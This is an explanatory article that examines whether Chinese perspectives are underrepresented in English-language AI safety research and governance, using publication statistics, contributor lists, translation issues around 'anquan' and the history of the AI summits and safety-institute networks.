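# Western-centred framing in global AI governance and the underrepresentation of Chinese perspectives in English-language AI safety discussion

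## What does the complaint claim, and who makes it?

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). In English-language use, AI safety means work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, often with a focus on the most capable ones. The international discussion of both is largely in English, and many scholars and officials complain that American and European governments, laboratories and researchers lead it. China builds some of the world's most advanced AI, regulates it in detail and has its own experts on its dangers. The critics say these experts' views are missing from the discussion or distorted in it.

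The complaint consists of four claims: few Chinese people take part in the discussion, people outside China rarely read or cite Chinese work, the discussion rests on Western terms and assumptions, and Western actors write the rules. "The West" here means the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false, and evidence that would settle one is mostly useless for settling the rest.

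### What would count as evidence

Chinese participation can be measured by counting authors on papers, delegates at meetings and signatures under declarations, but the reasons for an absence also matter. In May 2024 ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, publicly backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, an opinion piece for the state-owned China Daily, two Chinese scholars, Li and Li (2024), attributed China's absence to its "intention to distance itself" from West-centred norm-setting. They also ended the piece by insisting that China "must not be excluded". An attendance list doesn't show whether a country was not invited or declined to come, so a record of invitations and refusals matters just as much.

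Measuring how much English-language readers follow Chinese work requires other evidence, such as citations, translations and press coverage, and a comparison with how much Chinese readers follow Western work. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Four months later the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that "little has been publicly reported" about it. Chinese readers seem to pay more attention to the West. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, found that a Chinese think tank's 2025 report cited a German working paper on jailbreaks (prompts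 that get round a model's safeguards) and Stanford University's AI Index. Ding called Chinese scholars and policymakers "very plugged into" global AI governance. These examples are only suggestive. The media sources, for instance, were chosen because they discussed the four essays, so they can't show how often Chinese media discuss Western work.

The claim about terms and assumptions is the hardest to test, partly because people tend to state it as a contrast between whole civilisations. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of governance frameworks, contrasts a Western emphasis on individual rights and dignity with Chinese and Confucian traditions that lean towards collective wellbeing. It also finds that both sides call for human oversight of AI decisions. If different principles lead to the same requirement, the difference in vocabulary has had no practical effect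 yet. Better evidence would trace a single term or test through English and Chinese documents and show that it changes what a developer has to do. Benchmarks, the standard question sets for scoring AI models, are a good place to look, because anyone can read the questions and see whose law and history they are based on.

Evidence about who writes the rules comes from drafts, votes, adopted wording and who then has to comply. Attendance is a poor guide because a delegation can sit through every session without influencing the text. The claim about who writes the rules also does not hold everywhere. Chinese authorities write the rules that apply inside China, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. The open question is who writes the rules that cross borders, including technical standards and laws with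 effects abroad.

### Who complains, and what they want

Chinese officials mostly make the claim about rules. President Xi Jinping opened Shanghai's annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2026 by saying that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", in the official English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He named no country, but he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which seems to refer to American export controls on advanced chips. He called for an important role for the United Nations, closer alignment of governance rules and technical standards, and help for developing countries. He also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. State media took up the theme.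 *From solo to symphony* (2026), a commentary in China Today, says the question is now "who will write the score".

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents a longer and more careful version of Beijing's case. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Its contributors come from Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese universities, and from universities in Britain, Germany and Brazil, although the writing group was Chinese. The contributors blame export controls and a "zero-sum game mindset" for reducing the room for cooperation, and propose a framework centred on the UN.

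Beijing stands to gain from such a framework. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that China's proposals put sovereignty and state control first and leave little room for non-governmental actors. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, a report for a research centre at Leiden University, add that the initiatives impose no specific commitments but help China claim the moral high ground and win partners. The complaint may still be true, but an official's statement of it is weak evidence for it.

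A different group speaks for the "global majority", a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania who have been disadvantaged by economic and racial hierarchies. Chinasa Okolo argues in *A new writing series* (2025) that the dominant discussion of AI safety reflects "a distinctly Western epistemological framework", meaning Western ideas of what counts as knowledge. Okolo wants researchers to test models against exams such as the West African school certificate as well as the American bar exam, funders to pay for local datasets, and everyone to spend less time on speculative threats to human existence and more on harms that people suffer now. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the "limited contribution of African perspectives".

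These scholars describe China as one of the powers that the rest of the world has to deal with, so their work is mostly not evidence that China is underrepresented. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe computing power, data and expertise as concentrated in the West "with China as a notable exception". They list the Chinese company Baidu with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the firms that set de facto standards for everyone else. Okolo's 2025 essay lists Central, South and Southeast Asia among the underrepresented regions but not East Asia, and it mentions China as an exporter whose AI systems need more transparency. Xi, however, presents WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South.

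Western researchers who study China complain mainly about ignorance. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that regulatory mechanisms on each side are "often wildly misunderstood from afar". He wants the two governments to talk regularly because, he argues, leaders without information will assume that the other country has dropped all caution in a race for the most powerful system. He also wants American officials to learn from how Chinese regulation works without copying it, since much of it conflicts with American views on free speech and state power.

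These researchers disagree about what Western readers get wrong. Qiao-Franco and van Beek think Western analysts overemphasize ideology. In their view, practical technical, economic and social concerns drive most Chinese AI policy, and the party slogans in the documents mainly signal loyalty. Alex Colville, in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), worries about Western readers who are too trusting and who conclude, when Chinese companies pledge "AI safety", that both sides mean the same thing.

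### Whose views are "Chinese perspectives"?

The phrase "Chinese perspectives" covers people and institutions with different jobs and, fairly often, different opinions. The party-state leadership, meaning the heads of the Chinese Communist Party and of the government it runs, sets broad goals and leaves ministries to turn them into policy. Qiao-Franco and van Beek liken these goals to wish lists. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and public-facing AI, does much of the policy work. It tends to favour strict control, while the ministries responsible for science and for industry usually prefer looser control.

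TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes most of China's AI safety standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most influential AI standards body, and treats the second edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, as a guide to how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that also tests AI models, wrote the report that Ding found so well informed. Less encouragingly, Ding noticed that the first version of CAICT's safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested models for an "appeal for power" and hostility to humanity, while the update for early 2025 gave results only for hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

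Sheehan (2024) writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, because they fill the government's advisory bodies and company bosses are less eager to lead public debate. The best known is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. In 2023 he and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. At WAIC in 2024 Yao called for research to shift quickly towards safety, but Gao Wen, who heads a major laboratory and once briefed the party's Politburo on AI, described human-level general AI as a distant possibility.

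Companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI build the models, and Sheehan found that, as of 2024, the leading companies published relatively little safety research. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, reports on all of this for English readers. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, covers laws, standards, technical papers and experts' warnings. Concordia AI does not oversell them. For example, it noted that a new standard for AI emergencies only briefly mentions frontier risks, which are those of the most capable general-purpose models.

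The party's political goals limit this variety because, as Colville stresses, they constrain what individual companies and scientists can do. Still, a reader who sees "China thinks" should ask who in China thinks so, and in what capacity.

### One word for "safety" and "security"

Some of the misreading comes from the Chinese word anquan (安全), which means both "safety" and "security" and in policy texts can extend to political and social stability. Translators into English have to choose one. In his July 2026 speech Xi asked: 当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？ The official English text has "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" The newsletter Sinocism's edited AI translation of the same speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), has "how is safety to be guaranteed?" Xi seems to be asking about hackers or hostile states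 in the first version and about harm from the algorithm itself in the second, and the Chinese allows both readings. Later in the speech, where Xi objects to countries that place their own anquan above other countries', the word only makes sense as national security.

Context often helps, though it may not settle the meaning. In July 2024 the party leadership promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official translation. Sheehan inferred the likely meaning from where the clause appears. It is in a section on national security, among measures on disasters, food and drug safety and biological threats, while the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to the public, not censorship. It remained unclear which dangers they meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy,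 and a later article in the party's newspaper mentioned the risks of large general-purpose models.

Elsewhere the same word refers largely to censorship. The title of one draft national standard for generative AI contains anquan twice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, rendering the word first as "cybersecurity" and then as "safety". CSET notes that the draft deals mainly with content the party finds objectionable. Colville bases his warning on such standards, which list violations of "core socialist values" as the first risk. He is right about those standards, but he goes too far when he uses them to explain what Chinese institutions generally mean by AI safety, because the word means something else in the 2024 party document.

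The word "security" can also mislead. *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019), a translation from DigiChina, a Stanford University project, has a passage on "security issues" that ranges from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. English speakers would call this AI safety, but a reader searching for Chinese work on that subject could easily pass over a paper with "security" in its title.

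### Which West?

The term "the West" needs the same care as "China", because Western governments approach AI differently. The EU's binding AI Act sorts systems by risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and bans those in the top category. The US federal government's AI Risk Management Framework offers organisations voluntary methods. Kong (2025) writes in *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* that at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the American delegation put the freedom to develop frontier AI first, the EU concentrated on regulation, and China argued for equal rights to development. China and 60 other countries then signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

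This matters most for the claim that Western actors write the rules. Okolo and Raji describe the spread of European law to other countries, known as the Brussels effect, and separately the hold that large technology companies, mainly American and Chinese, have over working practice. Someone who objects to the first is criticising the EU, but an objection to the second applies to Chinese companies as well as American ones. Chinese writers also distinguish between the EU and the United States. A 2025 commentary in China Daily criticised the "deregulation-driven posture" of the United States and treated the EU's choice of governance model as still open. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that when Chinese legal scholars drew up a model AI law in 2024, they borrowed the idea of sorting systems into tiers from the EU's AI Act.

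## How large is the Chinese share of English-language AI safety research?

The claim about participation is the easiest of the four to test with numbers, because research papers list their authors' employers. The most thorough count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to CSET, the Georgetown research centre. ETO lists 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation (21% of the world total) and 6,772 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation (12%). Germany is third with 2,588 and the United Kingdom fourth with 2,471.

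China is therefore the second-largest contributor, and Chinese researchers are not absent from the English-language literature. Whether 12% is too low depends on what ETO counts as safety research and on what share one would expect China to have.

### What ETO counts

Nobody keeps an authoritative list of AI safety papers, so ETO trained a classifier to find them in a database of more than 280 million scholarly works. ETO's *Documentation: Merged Academic Corpus* describes the steps. The staff first wrote a definition of safety research, covering robustness, unwanted bias, explainability, value alignment and misspecification (giving a system a goal that differs from what its designers wanted). They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. They then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly keyword matches, applied them to the same articles and 15,000 more, and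 trained the classifier on the resulting labels.

Among articles that the staff had labelled by hand, the classifier found 80% of the safety research, and 73% of the articles it tagged as safety research were tagged correctly. A second group of researchers, using the same definition, independently labelled 256 of these articles and agreed with the staff 75% of the time. Because people disagree about which articles count as safety research, no classifier could produce an exact count.

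The definition is also very broad. ETO aimed to capture "everything in the ballpark", and in its first survey it listed data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the prominent topics. A paper on gender bias in hiring software would count the same as one on loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. China's share of research on the most extreme dangers, which is what many English-speaking readers understand by "AI safety", could therefore be higher or lower than 12%.

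Two other choices affect the Chinese figure in particular. ETO assigns an article to a country by the author's employer, so an article by a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American, and an article by one author in Beijing and one in Boston counts once for each country. ETO also includes only articles with an English title or abstract. An article written in Chinese with an English abstract could qualify, but many Chinese journals are not in the database. ETO's *Documentation: ETO Research Almanac* advises readers to interpret the figures on China "especially carefully" for this reason.

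The six-year totals don't show how much faster Chinese output grew than American output. According to ETO, Chinese output grew 365% between 2019 and 2024, while American output grew 66%. Assuming each country grew at a steady yearly rate, Chinese output rose from about 460 articles to about 2,100, and American output from about 1,500 to about 2,500. On that estimate, Chinese output went from under a third of the American figure to about 85% of it.

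Universities and state institutes do most of this work. Tsinghua University (588 articles) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494) rank second and third in the world, behind Carnegie Mellon University (646). Tencent (162) and Alibaba (125) are among the ten most productive companies, although Microsoft has 326. This is somewhat at odds with Sheehan's finding that, as of 2024, leading Chinese companies published relatively little safety research. ETO's broad definition may explain the difference, since a company can publish a lot on robustness and bias without studying the dangers of its most capable models.

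### Volume and citations

ETO has a second, smaller table in which the United States has 1,643 safety articles (30%) and China 916 (16%). This table covers only the most-cited work. The Almanac, ETO's online dashboard, has a "top-cited" switch that, according to its documentation, limits the data to the most-cited 10% of each year's articles. The totals are consistent with this. If 1,643 articles are 30%, the table's total is about 5,500, and if 11,829 articles are 21%, the full total is about 56,000, roughly ten times as many. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* also describes the corresponding figures for another topic, autonomy, as the top 10% most cited.

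Across the two tables, 1,643 of the 11,829 American articles (13.9%) and 916 of the 6,772 Chinese articles (13.5%) reached the top tenth. An article from China was thus about as likely to become highly cited as one from the United States. China has fewer highly cited safety articles because its researchers published fewer articles, not because other researchers ignored a larger share of their work.

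The United States does better on average citations, with 48 per safety article to China's 36. Among top-cited articles, the averages are 235 and 172. Tsinghua has more top-cited articles than any other organisation, 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, but Carnegie Mellon's have more than twice as many citations on average. American institutions seem to produce more of the few papers that nearly everyone in the field cites. Part of the difference may be due to age, because Chinese output grew so fast that more of it is recent and has had less time to collect citations. The top-tenth comparison avoids this problem by ranking each article only against others from the same year.

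These figures don't show who cited the articles. A Chinese article could reach the top tenth entirely on citations from other researchers in China, even if nobody in Washington or Brussels read it. Articles with both Chinese and American authors also raise both countries' figures, and the tables don't separate them out. The calculation is evidence against the idea that Chinese safety papers are both fewer and less noticed by other researchers, but it gives very little indication of whether English-language policy writers read them.

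### Why older figures differ

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, puts the American share of all AI safety articles, not just the top-cited ones, at 30%. An earlier ETO release, *The state of global AI safety research*, covers 2017 to 2022 and puts it at 40%. China's share was 12% each time. Together, the three releases suggest that the American share has almost halved while China's has not changed.

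Some of that fall may be real, as research has spread to more countries, but revisions to the data probably explain much of the latest drop. The 2018–2023 release counted about 45,000 safety articles, of which 30%, or about 13,500, were American. ETO now finds only 11,829 American articles for a period that starts and ends one year later, even though American output was rising. Growth in other countries would lower the American share without reducing the number of American articles.

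ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes what changed in between. ETO built a new system for matching authors to organisations and countries, and warned that this had lowered some publication counts. It also removed data from Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost roughly 7% of its publications, a loss it found to be fairly even across regions. ETO does not connect these changes to the American safety figures, but the corrected affiliations are the most likely cause, and the three releases shouldn't be read as a trend.

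### Compared with China's share of all AI research

A 12% share would be large for most countries, but it looks small for China because China produces so much other AI research. ETO applies the same counting rules to AI research as a whole, so China's share of safety research can be fairly compared with its share of all AI research.

| ETO count, 2019–2024 | United States | China | Chinese articles per 100 American |
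|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, all articles | 11,829 (21%) | 6,772 (12%) | 57 |
| AI safety, top-cited | 1,643 (30%) | 916 (16%) | 56 |
| All AI, all articles | 261,681 (14%) | 459,932 (25%) | 176 |
| All AI, top-cited | 43,026 (24%) | 59,577 (33%) | 138 |

China's share of safety research is about half its share of AI research, while the American share of safety research is one and a half times the American share of AI research. Safety makes up about 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones. This is the best numerical evidence that Chinese researchers are underrepresented in the field, but only relative to China's share of AI research. It doesn't show whether they faced obstacles in publishing on safety or preferred other subjects.

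The comparison only works because both figures come from the same database. Other sources give very different numbers for China's share of AI research. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) reports that China's share rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 35.9% in 2025, while the United States' share fell from 27.6% to 12.0%. In ETO's data, China's share of safety research is about half its share of AI research. Comparing ETO's 12% for safety research with Hung's 36% for AI research would make it seem to be only a third.

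The datasets differ in how they count papers and which years they cover. Hung uses fractional counting, which divides the credit for a paper among its authors, so a paper with four American authors, one Chinese and one French gives China a sixth of a point. ETO would give China a full point. Hung's 36% covers a single year, and ETO's 12% covers six. The database behind Hung's figures also lists authors' institutions for only about 51% of AI publications, so the shares describe only those publications.

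Estimates of China's share differ even for a single year. Hung puts it at 33.1% in 2024, while the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, puts it at 17.8% and the United States' share at 7.3%, according to *China closes the AI model gap* (2026), on ciw.news. All of these sources put China well ahead of the United States, so the ranking is reliable, but the exact percentages are not, and a ratio between two of them is even less reliable.

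### A sudden Chinese lead at the big conferences

China has a large lead in more recent figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts papers on "responsible AI" at six leading conferences, using keywords to find work on privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. China's count rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while the United States' fell from 788 to 394.

If these figures are right, ETO's data, which stop at 2024, are already out of date. There are reasons to wait before relying on the new figures, though. The American figure fell by exactly half in a year when the number of responsible AI papers at these conferences rose by 19%, from 1,278 to 1,521. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. But China has held that lead for years, so it doesn't explain why the reversal in responsible AI happened in a single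 year. Some of the shift may come from how the Index identified papers or assigned them to countries, and another year of data would help show whether it does.

The category is also broader than safety. Security and safety was the largest of its four subjects in 2025, with 641 papers, but the country totals combine all four. China could therefore trail in safety despite leading overall, or it could lead in safety by even more. Over the period from 2019 to 2025, the United States remains ahead.

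### Who writes about bias and fairness

A single total can also hide large differences between topics. ETO's definition of safety, for example, includes research on bias. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 publications on bias in AI, nearly all from 2015 onwards. They found 1,145 authors at American institutions, on 389 papers, and 241 at Chinese institutions, on 60 papers. Americans were the first authors of almost half the papers. China had the second-highest number of authors, but the United Kingdom had more papers than China.

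Shrestha and colleagues sorted the papers into five themes. China accounts for 19.1% of contributions on language models and language processing, and also 19.1% on recommender systems, which suggest products or videos. Its share is 4.0% in health AI and 1.5% in general fairness, the largest theme, where the United States accounts for 55.4%.

The general fairness papers matter more than the others because researchers use them to define what a fair system is and how to measure it, and people who work on hospital software or chatbots then adopt those definitions. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a small group of countries may be passing off local assumptions as general principles. Their figures are some of the best quantitative support for the claim that the discussion rests on Western terms and assumptions, but they show only who wrote the definitions, not that researchers in Beijing or Shanghai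 would have written different ones. Shrestha and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that the resulting methods work less well elsewhere.

Their search was itself biased, because they used English search terms in databases that mostly index English-language journals and added one American-run conference on fairness by hand. They think wider coverage might change the size of the imbalance but would probably not reverse it. That seems right for the United States and China on general fairness, since it would take a very large body of missing work to close a gap of 55% to 1.5%. China's true share could still be well above 1.5%.

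### The International AI Safety Report

Besides research papers, the discussion includes summaries of the research that governments rely on, and the people who write them decide which findings reach ministers. The most prominent is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Readers can use the contributor lists in the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) to count Chinese participants in each role.

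- Of 33 writers, not counting the chair, Yoshua Bengio, one works at a Chinese organisation: Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI.
- Of 24 senior advisers, two are at Tsinghua University: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.
- Of 18 companies that reviewed a draft, none is Chinese. The list includes LG AI Research and Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, so it is not purely Western.
- China is among the more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated members of the expert advisory panel.

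China's nominee to the report's expert advisory panel was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the British government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*, a list last updated in July 2025. The American nominee on that list was an official of the US Department of Commerce. When the report came out in February 2026, its list of nominating countries included China but not the United States.

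Chinese participation in the report is limited, and it is lowest on the writing team, where it amounts to one of 33 writers (3%). By comparison, China's share of the safety articles that ETO counted is 12%. This matters because the writing team had full discretion over the text, while the panel and the senior advisers commented on drafts. The absence of Chinese companies is perhaps more striking, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and others build some of the models whose risks the report assesses. The lists do not show whether anyone asked these companies to review it.

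A contributor's employer is also an imperfect guide to what they know. Scott Singer, one of the writers, works for the Carnegie Endowment and is Sheehan's co-author on Chinese views of AI risks. Singer counts as American by employer, but Singer's involvement presumably makes the report less likely to omit Chinese sources. The acknowledgements also list dozens of informal reviewers without their employers, so the list alone isn't enough to sort them by country.

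### What the counts leave out

The largest omission is research published only in Chinese, which ETO says it left out because Chinese policies have made data on such publications difficult to get. China's total output of safety research must therefore be larger than 6,772 articles, though nobody can say with confidence by how much. The omission is a serious flaw when comparing how much effort the two countries put into safety, but it is reasonable for the narrower question of how visible Chinese researchers are in English, since most English-speaking readers could not read the missing work anyway.

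ETO's database also leaves out research that companies and armed forces on both sides do not publish, and most writing other than papers. It covers journals, preprint servers (where researchers post papers before a journal has reviewed them) and similar outlets. Much of the English-language argument about AI safety takes place in essays, online forums, company reports and think-tank publications, and many of the people who shape policy prefer these to conference papers. China's share of authors in that literature might well be much smaller than 12%, but nobody seems to have counted them.

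A count of papers would also miss much of the Chinese material that matters most for governance, such as TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and CAICT's safety benchmark. A standard can determine what a Chinese company has to test before it launches a model even if no researcher cites it. Academics sit on many of the Chinese government's advisory bodies, as Sheehan has pointed out, so a scientist with few English publications may have more influence on policy than a prolific one.

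## Who has set the agenda at international AI meetings, and how has China responded?

Governments usually need an invitation to attend a summit. In 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, counted which countries had joined seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118, most of them in the Global South, had joined none. China had joined at least one but not all seven.

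### The seven initiatives

| Initiative | Who could take part | China |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and others that chose to adhere | No |
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | The G20's large economies | Yes |
| Council of Europe AI convention, drafting group, 2022–2024 | Council members and some other states | No |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), ministerial declaration, 2022 | GPAI members | No |
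| G7 ministers' statement, 2023 | The G7 | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Countries at the first AI safety summit | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Countries at the second summit | No, although it attended |

The Advisory Body counted a country as a party to an initiative if it had endorsed the relevant document. By that rule, China was one of 23 countries that had joined two initiatives, while India had joined four.

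The choice of initiatives partly explains the figure of seven. One of the initiatives is a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have joined them all. Two other countries had joined the remaining six, so nine countries would have a full set if the G7 statement were left out. The figure of 118 would stay the same, because every G7 member had also joined the other six.

Exclusion also varied widely by region. According to the UN report, every country in the Western European and Others Group had joined at least one initiative, while 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 48 of 54 in the African group had joined none. China had more access than most of its neighbours, but far less than countries with a much smaller AI industry.

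The count leaves out the UN's own agreements, where China is on an equal footing with other countries. These include the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one of which China sponsored. The Advisory Body excluded them because it wanted to show what happens outside the UN, but the count therefore measures the settings in which China is weakest.

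Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, saw a leaked draft and thought the numbers were unremarkable. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, argued that the G7 countries had naturally taken the lead because AI had advanced furthest there, which gave them the most urgent need to act and the means to do it. He also argued that small groups of like-minded countries could move faster than 193 governments with very different interests, and that the count ignored indirect participation, such as the African Union's presence at G7 summits.

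This is a reasonable explanation for most of the 118, but not for China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's 2026 estimate that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries shared the remaining 10%, so each of the other six G7 members had less than China. If membership had depended on leading in AI, China would have been included before Italy or Canada. Kerry's other point, about like-minded countries, explains China's absence much better, because the members of these groups did not regard China as like-minded.

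Who is invited to a meeting also affects what it discusses. The UN's AI Advisory Body named five subjects that mattered to some regions but got little attention from the major initiatives: the governance of training data, access to computing power, help in building AI capacity, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict. China has since centred its AI diplomacy on two of these, access to computing power and help in building capacity.

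### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, publicly urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation, but Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the EU. By signing, China formally accepted the declaration's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, which is the concern English-speaking researchers usually mean by AI safety.

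On the second day, Sunak gathered the heads of leading AI companies and a smaller group of governments, which Britain described as like-minded. They agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. China had signed the general statement but did not take part in this session, and the practical work on testing went to the smaller group.

The organisers of the May 2024 Seoul summit built this division into the programme. The online leaders' session was for the G7, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the EU. The leaders issued a declaration and a statement of intent on safety science, which led to the network of AI safety institutes. In the declaration, as published by the UK government, they promised to work through the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and GPAI. China belongs only to the UN and the G20.

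China attended the ministers' meeting the next day but didn't sign the statement, which 27 countries and the EU endorsed. Li and Li's explanation, that China chose to keep its distance, fits this meeting. It doesn't fit the leaders' session, where China had no seat to decline, so both versions of the story are partly true of this summit.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI went further than its government by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. It was one of 16 companies that promised to publish how they would identify and limit severe risks from their models.

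The roles had changed by the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the declaration and the United States and the United Kingdom refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation and against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Both countries had joined every initiative in the UN Advisory Body's sample, which did not include the Paris declaration.

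India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom, endorsed its declaration. The summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year holiday, so the size of China's delegation would be a poor measure of its interest. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, recommends that governments link the results of such summits to the UN's new AI bodies so that the processes no longer run separately.

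The shift in the summits' focus from Bletchley to New Delhi probably made signing easier for China. Britain had organised the first summit around extreme risks from frontier AI. France and India gave much more space to jobs, access and development, which China had been asking for all along. India and France had their own reasons for wanting the change, so it was not only a gain for China. A declaration that more than 80 governments can sign is also unlikely to commit any of them to much.

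### The network of safety institutes

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not been at the leaders' session in Seoul, so the members were willing to admit a country from outside the original group, but they chose one with no significant advanced AI companies.

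In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network compares methods for testing models and runs joint tests. It can't approve, fine or ban anything, so its influence comes from the methods, which governments, companies and standards bodies may adopt.

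China's absence matters more for this kind of work than for a declaration. In one joint exercise, the institutes tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. No mainland Chinese institute took part. Researchers in member countries can speak Mandarin, but an institute in Beijing or Shanghai would have brought its own test questions and its own experience of how Chinese users misuse models. It would also have learnt how the others test, which some members may not have wanted.

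### China's counterpart

China faced a practical difficulty as well as a diplomatic one, because it had several candidates for a national AI safety institute and no obvious choice among them, while other countries had one institute each. Senior experts, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, instead backed a joint body, CnAISDA, which they launched at a side event during the Paris summit in February 2025.

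CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, describes it more accurately than its English one. The Chinese translates roughly as "China research network for AI development and safety", with "network" instead of "association" and development before safety (anquan, which can also mean security).

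China seems to have chosen a coalition mostly for domestic reasons. The CAC and the ministries disagree about how strict AI policy should be, and several candidate institutions have ties to particular ministries. Creating a single new institute would have forced the leadership to choose among them, and hiring people who already worked at Tsinghua or CAICT would have taken time. A coalition could start immediately and gave none of these bodies a reason to block it.

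The arrangement also limits what CnAISDA can do. It can speak for Chinese experts abroad, host meetings and pass research between its members. The Carnegie Endowment has described representing China internationally as CnAISDA's main job. The members still do the testing, each with its own benchmarks and equipment. CnAISDA also has no authority over companies. Providers of public generative AI services must complete the CAC's filing procedure (备案) before launch, and CnAISDA has no vote in that process.

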